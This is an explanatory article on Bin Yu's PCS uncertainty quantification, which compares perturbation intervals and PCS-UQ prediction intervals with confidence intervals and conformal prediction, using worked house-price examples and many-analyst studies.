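# Bin Yu's PCS uncertainty quantification: perturbation intervals and PCS prediction intervals

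## Confidence intervals, conformal prediction and the PCS principles

PCS uncertainty quantification is a family of statistical methods that put a range around a data result or a model's prediction. In the house-price example of *Producing the Final Prediction Results*, a chapter of the 2024 textbook *Veridical Data Science*, a predicted price of $143,000 becomes a range of $141,000 to $152,000. The width of the range should reflect the analyst's choices in cleaning the data and picking a model, as well as which houses happened to be in the dataset. Bin Yu, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, developed the methods with various coauthors, including Rebecca Barter, who co-wrote the textbook with her.

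The first version of PCS uncertainty quantification was the perturbation interval, and the most recent is PCS-UQ, a procedure for prediction intervals. The natural comparisons for both are two older tools, the confidence interval of classical statistics and conformal prediction, which turns the past errors of any model into an interval.

### An average price and a single price

Suppose an analyst has records of 100 house sales in one town and fits a straight line relating price to floor area. She might want to estimate the average price of all houses of a given size, or predict what one particular house of that size will sell for next week. The line gives the same best guess in both cases, but the uncertainty is very different.

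A confidence interval is for the first question. It estimates a parameter, which is a fixed but unknown quantity in an assumed probability model, such as the mean price at that floor area. The 95% confidence level is a property of the procedure. If the model is right and the analyst repeatedly drew fresh samples of 100 sales, 95% of the intervals she computed would contain the true mean. A prediction interval is for the second question, which is about a new outcome.

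Penn State's *SLR Estimation & Prediction*, a lesson on simple linear regression, gives the two formulas side by side. Both have the form estimate ± multiplier × standard error, and the standard errors are

- for the mean: √( MSE × ( 1/n + d ) )
- for a new case: √( MSE × ( 1 + 1/n + d ) )

Here n is the number of sales, MSE (mean squared error) estimates how widely individual prices scatter around the line, and d grows as the floor area in question moves away from the average in the data. The only difference is the extra 1, which accounts for the scatter of the individual house's price.

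That 1 makes the prediction interval much wider than the confidence interval. Suppose prices scatter around the line with a standard deviation of 20,000 dollars, the house is of average size (so d is zero) and the multiplier is about 2. With 100 sales, the confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus 4,000 dollars, and the prediction interval is plus or minus 40,200. With 10,000 sales, the confidence interval shrinks to plus or minus 400 dollars, while the prediction interval hardly changes. More data makes the estimate of the average price more precise but doesn't reduce the variation in price among houses of the same size.

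Both formulas assume a linear relationship and independent, normally distributed errors with constant variance. According to Penn State, the confidence interval tolerates departures from normality when the sample is large, whereas the prediction interval depends strongly on normality. This is awkward for machine learning, where people are mostly interested in individual predictions and few would defend a normal, constant-variance error model for a random forest or a neural network.

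### What 90% coverage can hide

Coverage is the share of cases in which an interval contains the true value. If 70% of the intervals for a set of houses contain the actual sale price, coverage on that set is 70%. The word has several meanings, depending on which cases are averaged, and much of the dispute over prediction intervals comes from the differences between them.

For a case with features X and outcome Y, a method gives the interval C(X). Marginal coverage at 90% means that Y falls in C(X) with probability at least 90% over all cases together. Subgroup coverage requires the same within a group, such as the houses in one neighborhood. Conditional coverage is the strictest, because it requires Y to fall in C(x) with probability at least 90% at each value x of the features.

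Suppose a program gives price intervals for 1,000 houses, 800 in newer suburbs and 200 in the old town. If the intervals contain the sale price for 760 of the suburban houses and 140 of the old-town houses, they cover 900 in total, and the software's seller can truthfully advertise 90% coverage. But coverage is 95% in the suburbs and only 70% in the old town, where the 30% miss rate is three times the advertised 10%.

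Intervals with the right marginal coverage can even fail for an entire subgroup. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2022) describes a population that is 90% group A and 10% group B. Intervals that always contain the true value for A and never do for B have 90% marginal coverage. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. A doctor tells each patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. Her ranges are right for 95% of patients overall, yet they could be wrong for every patient under 25.

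When the groups are known, Angelopoulos and Bates recommend computing coverage separately in each group and reporting the lowest figure, which would be 70% in the housing example.

### The bootstrap and the points it misses

The bootstrap estimates how much a result would change with a different sample, without collecting new data. From a dataset of n cases, the analyst draws n cases at random with replacement, refits the model on that resample, and repeats the process many times. Leo Breiman, who proposed averaging models fitted in this way, pointed out that a case may appear several times in a resample or not at all. For example, a resample of five houses A, B, C, D and E might be A, A, C, C, E, in which case the model trains without B and D.

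Each draw misses a particular house with probability 1 − 1/n, so all n draws miss it with probability (1 − 1/n) raised to the power n. This probability is 34.9% for ten houses and 36.6% for a hundred, and it approaches 1/e, or about 36.8%, as n grows. Each resample therefore misses roughly 37% of the data. JMP's documentation page *Bootstrap Forest Platform Overview* gives the usual name for the missed cases, out-of-bag observations.

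Out-of-bag predictions are useful because a model's error on its own training data understates its error on new data. With 1,000 resamples, each house is out of bag about 370 times, and averaging the predictions of those 370 models gives a forecast from models that were not trained on that house. The analyst gets held-out errors for the whole dataset and still uses every case to train some of the models.

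The spread of bootstrap predictions is too narrow to be a prediction interval, which must also account for the scatter of individual prices. In the example with 100 sales, the refitted lines would mostly agree to within about 4,000 dollars, which is roughly the confidence interval. If errors are normal, a range that narrow would contain the price of about one new house in six.

### Split conformal prediction, step by step

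Conformal prediction does this with held-out errors and needs no formula for how the errors are distributed. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) sets out the most common version, split conformal prediction, in four steps. Here are the steps with small numbers, in thousands of dollars.

1. Divide the past sales into two parts and fit any model to the first part.
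2. Use the model to predict each sale in the second part, and record the absolute errors. Suppose there are nine, and that in order of size they are 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 12.
3. Choose a target, here 80%. Multiply it by the number of held-out errors plus one and round up if necessary: 0.8 × 10 = 8. Take the 8th smallest error, which is 8.
4. For every new house, report the model's prediction plus or minus 8. A house with a prediction of 150 gets the interval from 142 to 158.

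The "plus one" in step 3 stands for the new house. Once it sells, there will be ten errors, and if nothing sets the new house apart from the nine held-out ones, its error is equally likely to take any rank from smallest to largest. The chance that it ranks among the eight smallest is 8 in 10, and in that event the price lies inside the interval. (Ties, such as the two 2s, can only push the chance up.)

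Exchangeability is the precise form of the idea that nothing sets the new house apart. A sequence of data points is exchangeable if every reordering has the same joint probability distribution, so the order carries no information. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, as are draws without replacement from a fixed list. Sales from 2019 followed by a sale from 2026 generally are not, because prices moved in between and the last sale is recognizably different from the rest.

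Under exchangeability, marginal coverage is at least 80% at any sample size, for any distribution of prices and any model. A bad model makes large errors on held-out data, so its intervals are wide.

Small calibration sets do have drawbacks. With the same nine errors, a 90% interval would use the 9th smallest, giving plus or minus 12. A 95% interval would need the 10th smallest of nine, which does not exist, so by convention the interval is infinite. A finite 95% interval requires at least 19 held-out cases. A subtler problem is that the 80% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as over new houses, and an analyst has only one calibration set. Angelopoulos and Bates give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets. With nine independent held-out errors and no ties, it is a Beta(8, 2) distribution, whose mean is 80%, but about one calibration set in five gives true coverage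 below 70%. With 1,000 held-out cases and a 90% target, coverage is typically between 88% and 92%, and they suggest using about that many held-out cases for most purposes.

Plus or minus 8 is also the same width for a standard bungalow and a strange mansion. This comes from the choice of score (the measure of how badly a case fits the model), and conformal prediction allows other scores. If a second model estimates the typical error σ(x) for each kind of house, the analyst can divide each held-out error by σ(x) before sorting. The interval is then the prediction plus or minus q × σ(x), where q is the selected ratio. With q = 2, a bungalow with a typical error of 3 gets plus or minus 6, and a mansion with a typical error of 15 gets plus or minus 30. Conformalized quantile regression instead starts with a model that estimates a lower and an upper quantile of the price, then moves both ends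 outward or inward by the same fixed amount. Angelopoulos and colleagues call the choice of score the most important decision in the procedure. Every score gives the same marginal guarantee, but a poor one can give intervals too wide to be useful.

### Why nobody can guarantee coverage at every input

Better scores tend to bring coverage closer to the target across different kinds of house. But no useful method can guarantee the target coverage at every input without assumptions about the distribution. Barber and colleagues restate a proof of this, due to Vovk and to Lei and Wasserman.

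The reason is easiest to see with a feature that varies continuously, like exact location. No past sale occurred at exactly the spot where the new house stands. Nearby sales are informative only if prices change smoothly from one spot to the next, which is an assumption about the distribution. Without it, prices could jump to any value at this spot, and the data would look practically the same. A method with a 90% guarantee at every input has to allow for each of those possibilities, so its interval must contain every conceivable number at least 90% of the time, which makes its average length infinite. The exception is a feature value that recurs with positive probability, such as "three bedrooms" when bedrooms are the only feature, because the analyst can look up past cases with the same value.

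Weakening the guarantee helps less than one might expect. Barber and colleagues consider requiring 95% coverage in every subgroup that makes up at least a tenth of the population. A crude way to get this is to demand 99.5% marginal coverage, because even if all the misses fell in one such subgroup, they would amount to no more than 5% of it. The intervals would be extremely wide, but Barber and colleagues' main theorem is that no distribution-free method can make them essentially shorter on average.

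An analyst has to settle for a weaker guarantee. She can name the groups in advance and calibrate each one separately, provided each has enough held-out cases. She can also require coverage only over neighborhoods of similar cases, or assume smoothness and accept a guarantee that holds only as the sample grows. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) is part of a line of work on relaxed guarantees of this sort. A method may still have good coverage in the old town on a particular dataset, but the theorem rules out guaranteeing this, so claims about subgroups need either an extra assumption or a test on data.

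### Predictability, computability, stability

Yu's approach starts from a different complaint, that the usual intervals take too much of an analysis for granted. Yu and Kumbier (2019), in *Veridical Data Science*, a paper with the same title as the later textbook, set out three principles. Predictability is a reality check in which models that predict badly on data not used to fit them are discarded. Computability means that the analysis is feasible with the available computing power, which can be a constraint when it involves refitting hundreds of models. Stability means that a conclusion should hold under reasonable changes to the data, the data cleaning and the model. Rewolinski and Yu (2025), in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI*, call this common sense and compare it to combining the opinions of good doctors when one is seriously ill.

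Of the three principles, stability goes furthest beyond the tools above. The bootstrap changes which cases are in the sample, but keeps the same cleaning decisions and usually the same algorithm. Those decisions can matter as much as the sample does. Rewolinski and Yu describe an exercise in which graduate students at Berkeley each cleaned the same medical dataset, following guidance from a clinician. The students handled missing and inconsistent entries in widely different ways, and the resulting variation in the models' predictive performance was comparable to the variation from bootstrapping each student's dataset. *Conclusion*, the textbook's last chapter, cites a more extreme case from social science. In 2022, Breznau and colleagues reported that 73 research teams used identical data to examine whether immigration reduces public support for social policies, and their answers ranged from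 large negative effects to large positive ones.

Much depends here on what counts as "reasonable", and no theorem determines that. Yu and Kumbier leave analysts to decide from their knowledge of the subject and of how the data came about, and ask them to write down and defend each choice so that others can disagree with it.

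## Perturbation intervals and how they differ from confidence intervals

The usual confidence intervals leave out the uncertainty that comes from the analyst's own choices. In a lecture at the University of Waterloo in September 2025, Yu argued that this omission often makes statisticians badly underestimate uncertainty, which leads to false discoveries and wasted follow-up work.

### How much the analyst's choices matter

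Part of Yu's evidence is the immigration study with 73 teams. *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis* (Breznau, Rinke, Wuttke and colleagues, 2022) reports numerical results from 71 of the teams, covering 1,253 models. With each team weighted equally, a quarter of the estimates were significantly negative, meaning that immigration reduces support for social policies. Another 17% were significantly positive, and the rest were not significantly different from zero. The teams also drew 89 conclusions (some teams gave two). They rejected the hypothesis in 54, supported it in 23 and said the data could not test it in 12.

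Calling these results opposite is a little misleading, because the effects were tiny. Mathur, Covington and VanderWeele made this criticism in *Variation across analysts in statistical significance, yet consistently small effect sizes* (2023), and Breznau, Rinke and Wuttke conceded in *Reply to Mathur et al* (2023) that they should have paid more attention to effect sizes. Much of the disagreement was about whether a small effect was positive or negative. In a similar exercise, reported in *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (2025), 146 teams estimated the effect of a policy from the same data. When they worked with few constraints, the middle half of their estimates spanned 3.1 percentage points.

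That spread, like the one in the immigration study, combines the effects of everything that analysts do differently. To separate the sources of variation, the economics teams repeated the task with a shared research design, then again with both the shared design and pre-cleaned data. Two classroom exercises at Berkeley focused on data cleaning. In 2021, three groups of students, each working with a doctor, cleaned the same records of children with head injuries under the same guidelines and built models to predict brain injury. Yu reports that the models' sensitivity, the share of real injuries they detect, varied by about 10% because of the cleaning. Bootstrapping each cleaned dataset produced about the same variation.

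The exercise that Rewolinski and Yu describe is a larger version of this, with 125 features for more than 43,000 children. Of the 57 students in the course, 19 let Rewolinski and Yu use their cleaned datasets. Some students had kept fewer than 20% of the features, and others had dropped nearly a third of the patients. Rewolinski and Yu first applied to each dataset a published rule that recommends a CT scan for children with signs of altered mental status or a skull fracture. Because the rule stayed the same, any difference in its results came from the cleaning. The highest false negative rate (the share of injured children the rule would miss) was more than seven times the lowest; the paper prints them as 0.38% and 0.05%.

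They then drew 100 bootstrap samples from each student's dataset. The false negative rate varied more between students than across the resamples of any one student's data, partly because of a few large outliers. When they fitted a logistic regression to each dataset instead of using the fixed rule, the interquartile range across students was wider than the bootstrap range for 14 of the 19 datasets.

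It is unclear how far this carries over to professional work, because the analysts were students on the first project of a course, and a clinical team might well refuse a cleaning that discards a third of the patients. The comparison also depends on the size of the dataset, because bootstrap variation shrinks as the number of patients grows, while differences due to cleaning need not. This dependence supports Yu's argument, since the analyst's choices may account for most of the remaining uncertainty in a very large dataset.

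### Building a perturbation interval

Yu and Kumbier propose measuring this uncertainty by making the choices in several ways and recording how much the answer changes. Their procedure has four steps.

1. **Formulate the problem.** The analyst decides what to predict, lists the data perturbations and models she can justify, and picks a target, which is the number whose uncertainty she wants to know. The notation for the target is T(D, λ), where D is one version of the data and λ is one model. It could be a predicted price or a regression coefficient.
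2. **Screen the models.** She measures each model's prediction error ℓ and keeps the models whose error is below a threshold τ. In symbols, Λ* = {λ ∈ Λ : ℓ(h(λ), x, y) < τ}, where Λ is the full list of models, h(λ) is the prediction function that model λ gives, and x and y are the features and outcomes. The threshold could be an accepted baseline in the field. Alternatively, she can keep the best k models, or all those about as accurate as the best one.
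3. **Compute the target.** She works out T(D, λ) for every surviving model on every version of the data.
4. **Report the spread.** For a single number, this could be the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile of the values from step 3.

If the analysis is for prediction, the analyst should not use the test data until the end. She can do the screening in step 2 by cross-validation, which means training on all but one block of the data, testing on the block left out, and repeating this for each block.

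Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the price of a standard three-bedroom house, in thousands of dollars. Some of her sales records are missing the lot size. Cleaning A drops those sales, and cleaning B fills in the neighborhood's median lot size. She considers a linear regression, a random forest and a crude rule that predicts the town's average price for every house. Their typical errors in cross-validation are 18, 16 and 45. She sets the threshold τ at 25, which excludes the crude rule and leaves two cleanings and two models. She then draws five bootstrap resamples of each cleaned dataset (in practice she would draw hundreds) and fits both models to each one.

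| Cleaning and model | Estimates from five resamples |
|---|---|
| A, linear regression | 196, 198, 200, 202, 204 |
| A, random forest | 202, 204, 206, 208, 210 |
| B, linear regression | 206, 208, 210, 212, 214 |
| B, random forest | 212, 214, 216, 218, 220 |

There are 20 values, so the range from the 10th to the 90th percentile leaves out the two lowest and the two highest. The perturbation interval is 200 to 216.

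If she had used only cleaning A and the linear regression, her estimates would have run from 196 to 204. A colleague who preferred cleaning B would have got 206 to 214 from the same model and the same original records. The two ranges don't overlap, yet neither analyst could have told from their own output that the cleaning mattered. More sales would narrow the range within each row of the table, but would not necessarily bring the ranges in different rows closer together.

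The interval from 200 to 216 is a range for the estimate. Like the spread of bootstrap predictions, it leaves out the scatter of individual sale prices, so it is not yet a prediction interval. To include that scatter, Yu's later methods stretch the range until it reaches a target coverage.

### What the percentiles mean

If the analyst keeps only one way of cleaning the data and one model, T(D, λ) varies only with the bootstrap resample. With 1,000 resamples, the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile is the ordinary 95% bootstrap confidence interval, which Yu and Kumbier treat as a special case of the perturbation interval. The 95% has roughly its usual meaning, provided the sales are independent draws from one population, the sample is large and the estimate is reasonably well behaved.

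That interpretation fails once the analyst uses two cleaning methods and two models. Bootstrap resampling imitates drawing a sample from a population, but nobody draws cleaning methods at random from a population. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile contains the middle 80% of the results from the analyses on the analyst's list, but no theorem guarantees that it has an 80% chance of containing the truth.

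The percentiles also depend on how she fills the list. Suppose she adds a third cleaning, which fills in the median lot size for the whole town and gives the same estimates as cleaning B. There are now 30 values, and leaving out three at each end gives 202 to 218. The interval has moved up by 2 because she counted nearly the same choice twice. Yu allows analysts to weight some choices more than others based on prior knowledge, which could correct for this, but they would then have to defend the weights too. Yu and Kumbier accept that the interval is only as reliable as the list, which must cover the full range of appropriate choices. They want subject experts and independent reviewers to check that it does.

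### Hypothesis tests and simulations

Yu and Kumbier also use perturbation intervals to test hypotheses. A conventional test gives a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. Researchers now commonly report p-values as small as 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁸, which depend on the far tail of an assumed distribution. There are rarely enough data to check the shape of that tail.

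In the PCS version, the analyst produces a dataset D₀ in which the null hypothesis holds, either by simulating it, for instance from known physical laws, or by setting aside real cases as controls. She then compares the perturbation intervals for D₀ with those for the observed data D. In a study of gene regulation in fruit flies, the null hypothesis was that certain interactions are equally frequent in different classes of genomic elements, and Yu and Kumbier used the inactive elements as the baseline. The analyst must again decide how large a difference counts and defend that choice.

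Simulations, in which the right answer was known, compared PCS inference with two other methods. One was selective inference, which corrects for using the same data to choose features and to draw inferences about them. The other was the standard large-sample normal approximation for linear models. Each dataset had 250 observations and came from one of six generating models, which were either sparse linear models, where only a few of the candidate features affect the outcome, or variants that broke the usual assumptions. One model had normal errors, while others had heavy-tailed errors, errors of unequal variance, missing features or a relationship of the wrong form.

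The evaluation used ROC curves, which plot the share of true features a method selects against the share of irrelevant features it selects as the selection cutoff loosens. PCS compared favorably with both competing methods under all six models.

An ROC curve depends only on the order in which a method ranks the features. Suppose a method ranks each feature by how far its interval lies from zero, relative to the interval's width. If every interval were ten times too narrow, the ranking and the curve would stay the same, but the intervals would usually miss the true coefficient. The simulations are therefore good evidence for using PCS to decide which genes to test first in the laboratory, and Yu and Kumbier chose ROC curves with that sort of use in mind. But the simulations don't show how often perturbation intervals contain the true coefficient.

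### Who decides what is appropriate?

One objection to perturbation intervals is that they depend on the analyst's choice of perturbations. Two analysts with different lists will get different intervals, and someone who wants a narrow interval can keep the list short. Yu and Kumbier concede that the choices are subjective but reply that a probability model is also a human choice, with "little objective meaning when the model is not justified". PCS at least requires the analyst to justify each perturbation in the publication and in a notebook that contains all the code, where reviewers can challenge the choice.

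This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks confidence intervals are objective. But a confidence interval has a stated coverage rate that holds if the probability model is right, while a perturbation interval shows only how far the result moved under the listed perturbations.

Documentation also can't capture choices that the analyst doesn't notice making. Breznau and colleagues identified 166 decisions in the teams' models, 107 of which were common to at least three teams. Those decisions explained only 2.6% of the variance in the numerical results. The researchers concluded that many analytical decisions are so small that people don't notice making them. If that is right, a documented list of perturbations could miss most of the real spread in results.

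The 2.6% probably understates how much the recorded choices matter. Breznau and colleagues also simulated 2,304 models by systematically varying the specification. Recorded choices should account for all the variation in such a simulation, yet 23 decisions explained only about 16% of it. Their regressions evidently miss much of the effect of the recorded choices, perhaps because the choices interact in complicated ways. The figure for real teams was still far below 16%, so some of the gap may well be due to choices that nobody recorded.

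Two related methods handle the list differently. Multiverse analysis repeats an analysis on many reasonable versions of the processed data and reports all the results, without the PCS prediction check. A hacking interval runs from the lowest to the highest result an analyst could reach within a set of allowed changes. For the 20 fits in the table, it would be 196 to 220. Counting a choice twice doesn't change a hacking interval, but a single extreme analysis can determine either end.

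Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, shares Yu's interest in the parts of data analysis that textbooks leave out. In *Statistical Workflow*, Gelman, Vehtari and McElreath (2025) mention veridical data science as a label for the problem of integrating data, domain knowledge, mathematical modeling and computation. They call fitting these practical steps into a general theory "an ongoing challenge", which does not amount to endorsing PCS as that theory. When they are unsure which model to use, they prefer predictive model averaging or Bayesian stacking, which weights the models so that their mixture predicts as well as possible. Adding a near copy of a model already in the mixture therefore changes the result very little. Stacking is harder to apply to data cleaning, because two cleaned datasets may not contain the same cases to predict.

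### When all the models are wrong together

Adding perturbations doesn't help if they all share the same flaw. Suppose sellers in the old town routinely under-report prices to save tax. Any model trained on the official records will underestimate prices there. If the models agree closely, the perturbation interval will be narrow but too low.

The prediction check does not catch this, since the held-out sales come from the same records. It might even lead the analyst to screen out the only model that was right, because a model that corrected for the under-reporting would predict the recorded prices less accurately than the others.

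Yu and Kumbier come closest to a reply when they distinguish two kinds of test data. Data held out from the original dataset can show whether a relationship holds in that sample, but the analyst needs data gathered under different conditions, such as in another city or a new cell line, to find out whether it holds elsewhere. They also write that a causal relationship implies predictability and stability across many experimental conditions, "but not vice versa", so experiments are still necessary. They would use stable results to choose which experiments to run, and they report that published physical experiments already supported 80% of the pairwise interactions found by iterative random forests, one of their methods.

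On this view, agreement among models that predict well is a minimum requirement for believing a result. In the old town, the analyst would need data that don't depend on what sellers tell the tax office, such as bank valuations, to discover that her narrow interval was wrong.

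## How a PCS prediction interval is computed, and its link to conformal prediction

A raw perturbation interval doesn't account for the scatter of individual outcomes, so it usually contains far fewer of them than a prediction interval should. In chapter 13 of the textbook *Veridical Data Science*, Yu and Barter predicted house prices in Ames, Iowa, with 1,680 models. For each house, they took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the predictions. Only 60.8% of these ranges contained the house's sale price.

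One reason is that no list of perturbations includes everything that might have gone differently. The other is that the raw range leaves out the scatter of actual prices around the typical price (aleatoric uncertainty). The spread of the predictions reflects only how precisely the analyst can estimate that typical price (epistemic uncertainty). More data makes the shortfall worse. With a million sales, refits of the same algorithm would agree almost exactly, and the raw range would contain hardly any actual prices.

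To make up the difference, Yu's methods stretch every range by one common factor, γ (gamma).

### The textbook procedure

Yu and Barter first set some houses aside as a validation set and others as a test set. The rest of the procedure has five steps.

1. **Clean the data in several ways.** Seven decisions, such as how many neighborhoods to keep separate and whether to work with the logarithm of the price, gave 336 distinct versions of the Ames data.
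2. **Screen the fits.** Yu and Barter trained five algorithms on each version: least squares, least absolute deviations, lasso, ridge regression and random forest. Of the 1,680 resulting fits, they kept the 168 with the lowest validation error.
3. **Bootstrap.** They retrained each surviving fit on 10 resamples of its cleaned dataset, which again gave 1,680 models.
4. **Calibrate.** For each validation house, they computed the median and the 5th and 95th percentiles of the predictions. They then looked for the γ at which 90% of the stretched ranges contained the sale price, and found 2.04.
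5. **Test.** With the same γ, the intervals for the test houses had 88% coverage.

The two-percentage-point shortfall in coverage may be due to chance. But the same validation houses were used to select the fits and then to set γ, so somewhat lower coverage on new houses is unsurprising.

The Ames results also support varying how the data are cleaned. On the default version of the data, the random forest had the lowest validation error. Across all 336 versions, none of the ten best fits was a random forest, and all ten used the logarithm or the square root of the price. An analyst who compared algorithms only on the default data would have chosen the random forest, although several linear models did better on differently prepared data.

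When the analyst uses several versions of the cleaning, each model can only handle a house cleaned in the same way as its training data, so a new house has to go through every surviving version. If some versions drop houses, the analyst should compare errors only on the houses that all versions keep, since otherwise a version could look accurate because it dropped the difficult cases. Each added version also requires more computation. Yu and Barter used only 10 resamples per fit because 100 would be too many for most laptops, and they recommend more where possible.

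### What PCS-UQ changes

Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) adapted this procedure in *PCS-UQ* but left out the cleaning choices. They used datasets without missing values and left the uncertainty that comes from cleaning for future work. They therefore omitted the part of Yu's approach that differs most from existing methods, and their experiments can't show how much it would have added.

They also replaced the fixed validation set in the calibration step with out-of-bag cases. A fixed set leaves less data for training and makes γ depend on which houses happen to be in it.

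For regression, the analyst starts with a list of candidate algorithms. She splits the data at random, trains each algorithm on one part and measures its error on the other. The k most accurate pass this prediction check. She then draws B bootstrap resamples from the whole dataset and refits these k algorithms to each resample.

For each house in the data, she collects the predictions of the models whose resample missed it, about 37% of the total. From these she takes the median m, a lower quantile l and an upper quantile u. If the target coverage is 1 − α, then l is the α/2 quantile and u is the 1 − α/2 quantile, so a 90% target again means the 5th and 95th percentiles. The stretched interval is

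[ m − γ(m − l), m + γ(u − m) ]

With γ = 1, this is the original range from l to u. She chooses the γ at which the intervals contain the target share of the known prices. For a new house, she applies the formula with the same γ to the predictions of all k × B models. γ multiplies the distances above and below the median separately, so if the predictions reach further above the median than below it, the final interval does too.

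The current settings are k = 1 and B = 1,000, so the prediction check keeps only the best-predicting algorithm, and the interval comes from 1,000 refits of it. In the earlier three-bedroom house example, PCS-UQ with cleaning A would keep only the random forest, whose estimates ran from 202 to 210. All the cleanings and models together gave 196 to 220.

With k = 1, disagreement between algorithms therefore no longer affects the interval's width. The analyst still screens several algorithms before choosing one, but a user of conformal prediction can do that too. A slide in Yu's Waterloo lecture nevertheless lists the use of multiple algorithms as a difference between PCS and split conformal prediction. That describes the textbook procedure well, but with k = 1, PCS uses multiple algorithms only for screening.

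The first version of PCS-UQ, from May 2025, was closer to the original idea. It kept three algorithms and used whichever combination of them gave the shortest intervals after calibration. The shortest of several calibrated intervals may be short partly by luck, so this rule can reduce coverage on new data.

### Finding gamma

We can score each house with a known price by the smallest γ at which its interval reaches that price. If the price y is above the median m, the score is (y − m)/(u − m), and if it is below, the score is (m − y)/(m − l). Suppose a house has a median prediction of 300 and a raw range from 290 to 312, in thousands of dollars. If it sold for 318, the score is 18/12, or 1.5. If it sold for 285, the score is 15/10, which is also 1.5. A score of 1 or less means the raw range contains the price.

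Suppose ten calibration houses have the scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.0 and 2.6, and the target coverage is 80%. The split conformal rule gives 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The 9th smallest score is 2.0, so γ is 2.0.

| | Median | Raw range | Interval with γ = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary house | 300 | 290 to 312 | 280 to 324 |
| Unusual house | 900 | 840 to 980 | 780 to 1,060 |

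PCS-UQ, as Agarwal and colleagues describe it, uses a slightly different rule and chooses γ to reach 80% coverage on the known data. Here γ would be 1.6, because 8 of the 10 scores are no higher than 1.6. The difference matters in a sample this small. If the new house is exchangeable with the ten calibration houses and there are no ties, the chance that its score is at most 1.6 is 8 in 11, or 73%, compared with 9 in 11, or 82%, for a γ of 2.0. With a thousand calibration houses, the probabilities under the two rules would differ by about a tenth of a percentage point.

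### Stretching the range or adding to it

Additive calibration is an alternative that moves both ends of every interval outward by the same amount. If reaching the target coverage requires moving each end by 30, the ordinary house's interval becomes 260 to 342, and the unusual house's becomes 810 to 1,010. Compared with stretching, the ordinary house's interval is nearly twice as wide (82 instead of 44), while the unusual house's is narrower (200 instead of 280).

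Agarwal and colleagues prefer multiplicative calibration because it adds the most width where the models disagree most, which should help groups with little data. This works if the spread of the predictions reflects the size of the errors. But the errors also include the scatter of individual prices, and there is no general reason for the spread to be proportional to that scatter. In a suburb with thousands of past sales where prices depend heavily on haggling, the models would agree closely on the typical price, so the intervals would stay narrow even after stretching, and many sales would fall outside them.

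A tiny spread can also distort γ. If a house has a raw range of 249.5 to 250.5 and a median of 250, and it sells for 260, its score is 10/0.5, or 20. Replacing the lowest score in the example with a score of 20 raises γ from 2.0 to 2.6. Replacing the two lowest scores this way raises γ to 20, which would give the ordinary house an interval from 100 to 540.

This has happened in practice with a closely related method. Sesia and Candès (2019), in *A comparison of some conformal quantile regression methods*, tested additive and multiplicative calibration on 12 datasets. The multiplicative version sometimes produced very wide intervals because the distance from the median to a quantile was close to zero. Coverage was about the same, but on every dataset the multiplicative intervals were wider on average than the additive ones, by 0.5% to 12%. Dividing by the full width of the raw range instead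 of one side of it made extreme scores less likely.

Those results may not carry over to PCS-UQ. Sesia and Candès started with quantile regression, which tries to estimate the scatter of the outcomes directly, so calibration had less to correct, whereas the Ames ranges had to double in width. Still, the tests are a reason not to assume multiplicative calibration is better in general.

Studentized conformal prediction also varies the width, using a second model to estimate the typical error for each kind of house. In the suburb with the haggling, this model could learn from thousands of sales that errors are large. For a rare kind of mansion, it would have far fewer sales to learn from. The PCS range may be wide there because the prediction depends on whether a resample includes the few similar sales. The Studentized interval is symmetric around the prediction, whereas the PCS interval need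 not be.

### Gamma as a conformal score

The calibration of γ closely resembles split conformal prediction, except that the score is how much a house's interval must be stretched to cover its actual value, instead of the absolute error of its prediction. Agarwal and colleagues use this connection to prove a coverage guarantee for a modified version of PCS-UQ. There, the analyst sets aside a calibration set that is not used in the prediction check or the bootstrapping. She computes a score for each case in that set and sets γ by the conformal rule, as in the example with ten houses.

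They prove in Theorem 1 that, if the data are exchangeable, the resulting interval contains a new outcome with probability at least 1 − α. The proof applies the usual conformal ranking argument to these scores.

Like other split conformal guarantees, this one is marginal and applies to any model, so it would still hold if the analyst skipped the prediction check and bootstrapped the worst algorithm on her list. In the Waterloo slides, Yu credits the prediction check and the bootstrap with the method's better performance, and the calibration step with the theoretical coverage.

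The score used in the calibration step is older than PCS-UQ. Kivaranovic, Johnson and Leeb (2019) used the same ratio in *Adaptive, Distribution-Free Prediction Intervals for Deep Networks* and proved the same marginal guarantee, for independent draws from one distribution. Their raw intervals came from a neural network with three outputs, which estimate the median and a lower and an upper quantile of the outcome. The slides call the calibration step a "new form of conformal inference", but the new element in PCS-UQ is that the raw interval comes from bootstrapped models that passed a prediction check.

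This changes how γ behaves as the training data grows. Kivaranovic and colleagues typically found a factor of at least 1 that approached 1 with more data, since the network then estimates the quantiles of the outcome better. In PCS-UQ with one algorithm, more data should increase γ. If four times as many sales halve the spread of the refitted models, and prices scatter as much as before, γ has to roughly double to keep the same coverage. A large γ is therefore not necessarily a sign of a bad model, since most of the remaining uncertainty may just be noise.

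### Why the main version has no proof

Theorem 1 does not cover the out-of-bag version that Agarwal and colleagues use in their main experiments. In that version, each house helps train the models that determine the other houses' scores. With B = 1,000, about 370 models produce the range for an old house, while all 1,000 produce the range for a new one. The prediction check also uses some of the houses that later determine γ. The new house is therefore not quite interchangeable with the old ones, and the ranking argument fails. The effect on coverage may well be small in a large dataset, but only experiments can provide evidence for that.

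According to Yu, conformal prediction relies on exchangeability, whereas PCS relies on the validation set being a good proxy for future data. These assumptions are hard to tell apart in practice, because a rise in house prices after the analyst collects her data would violate both.

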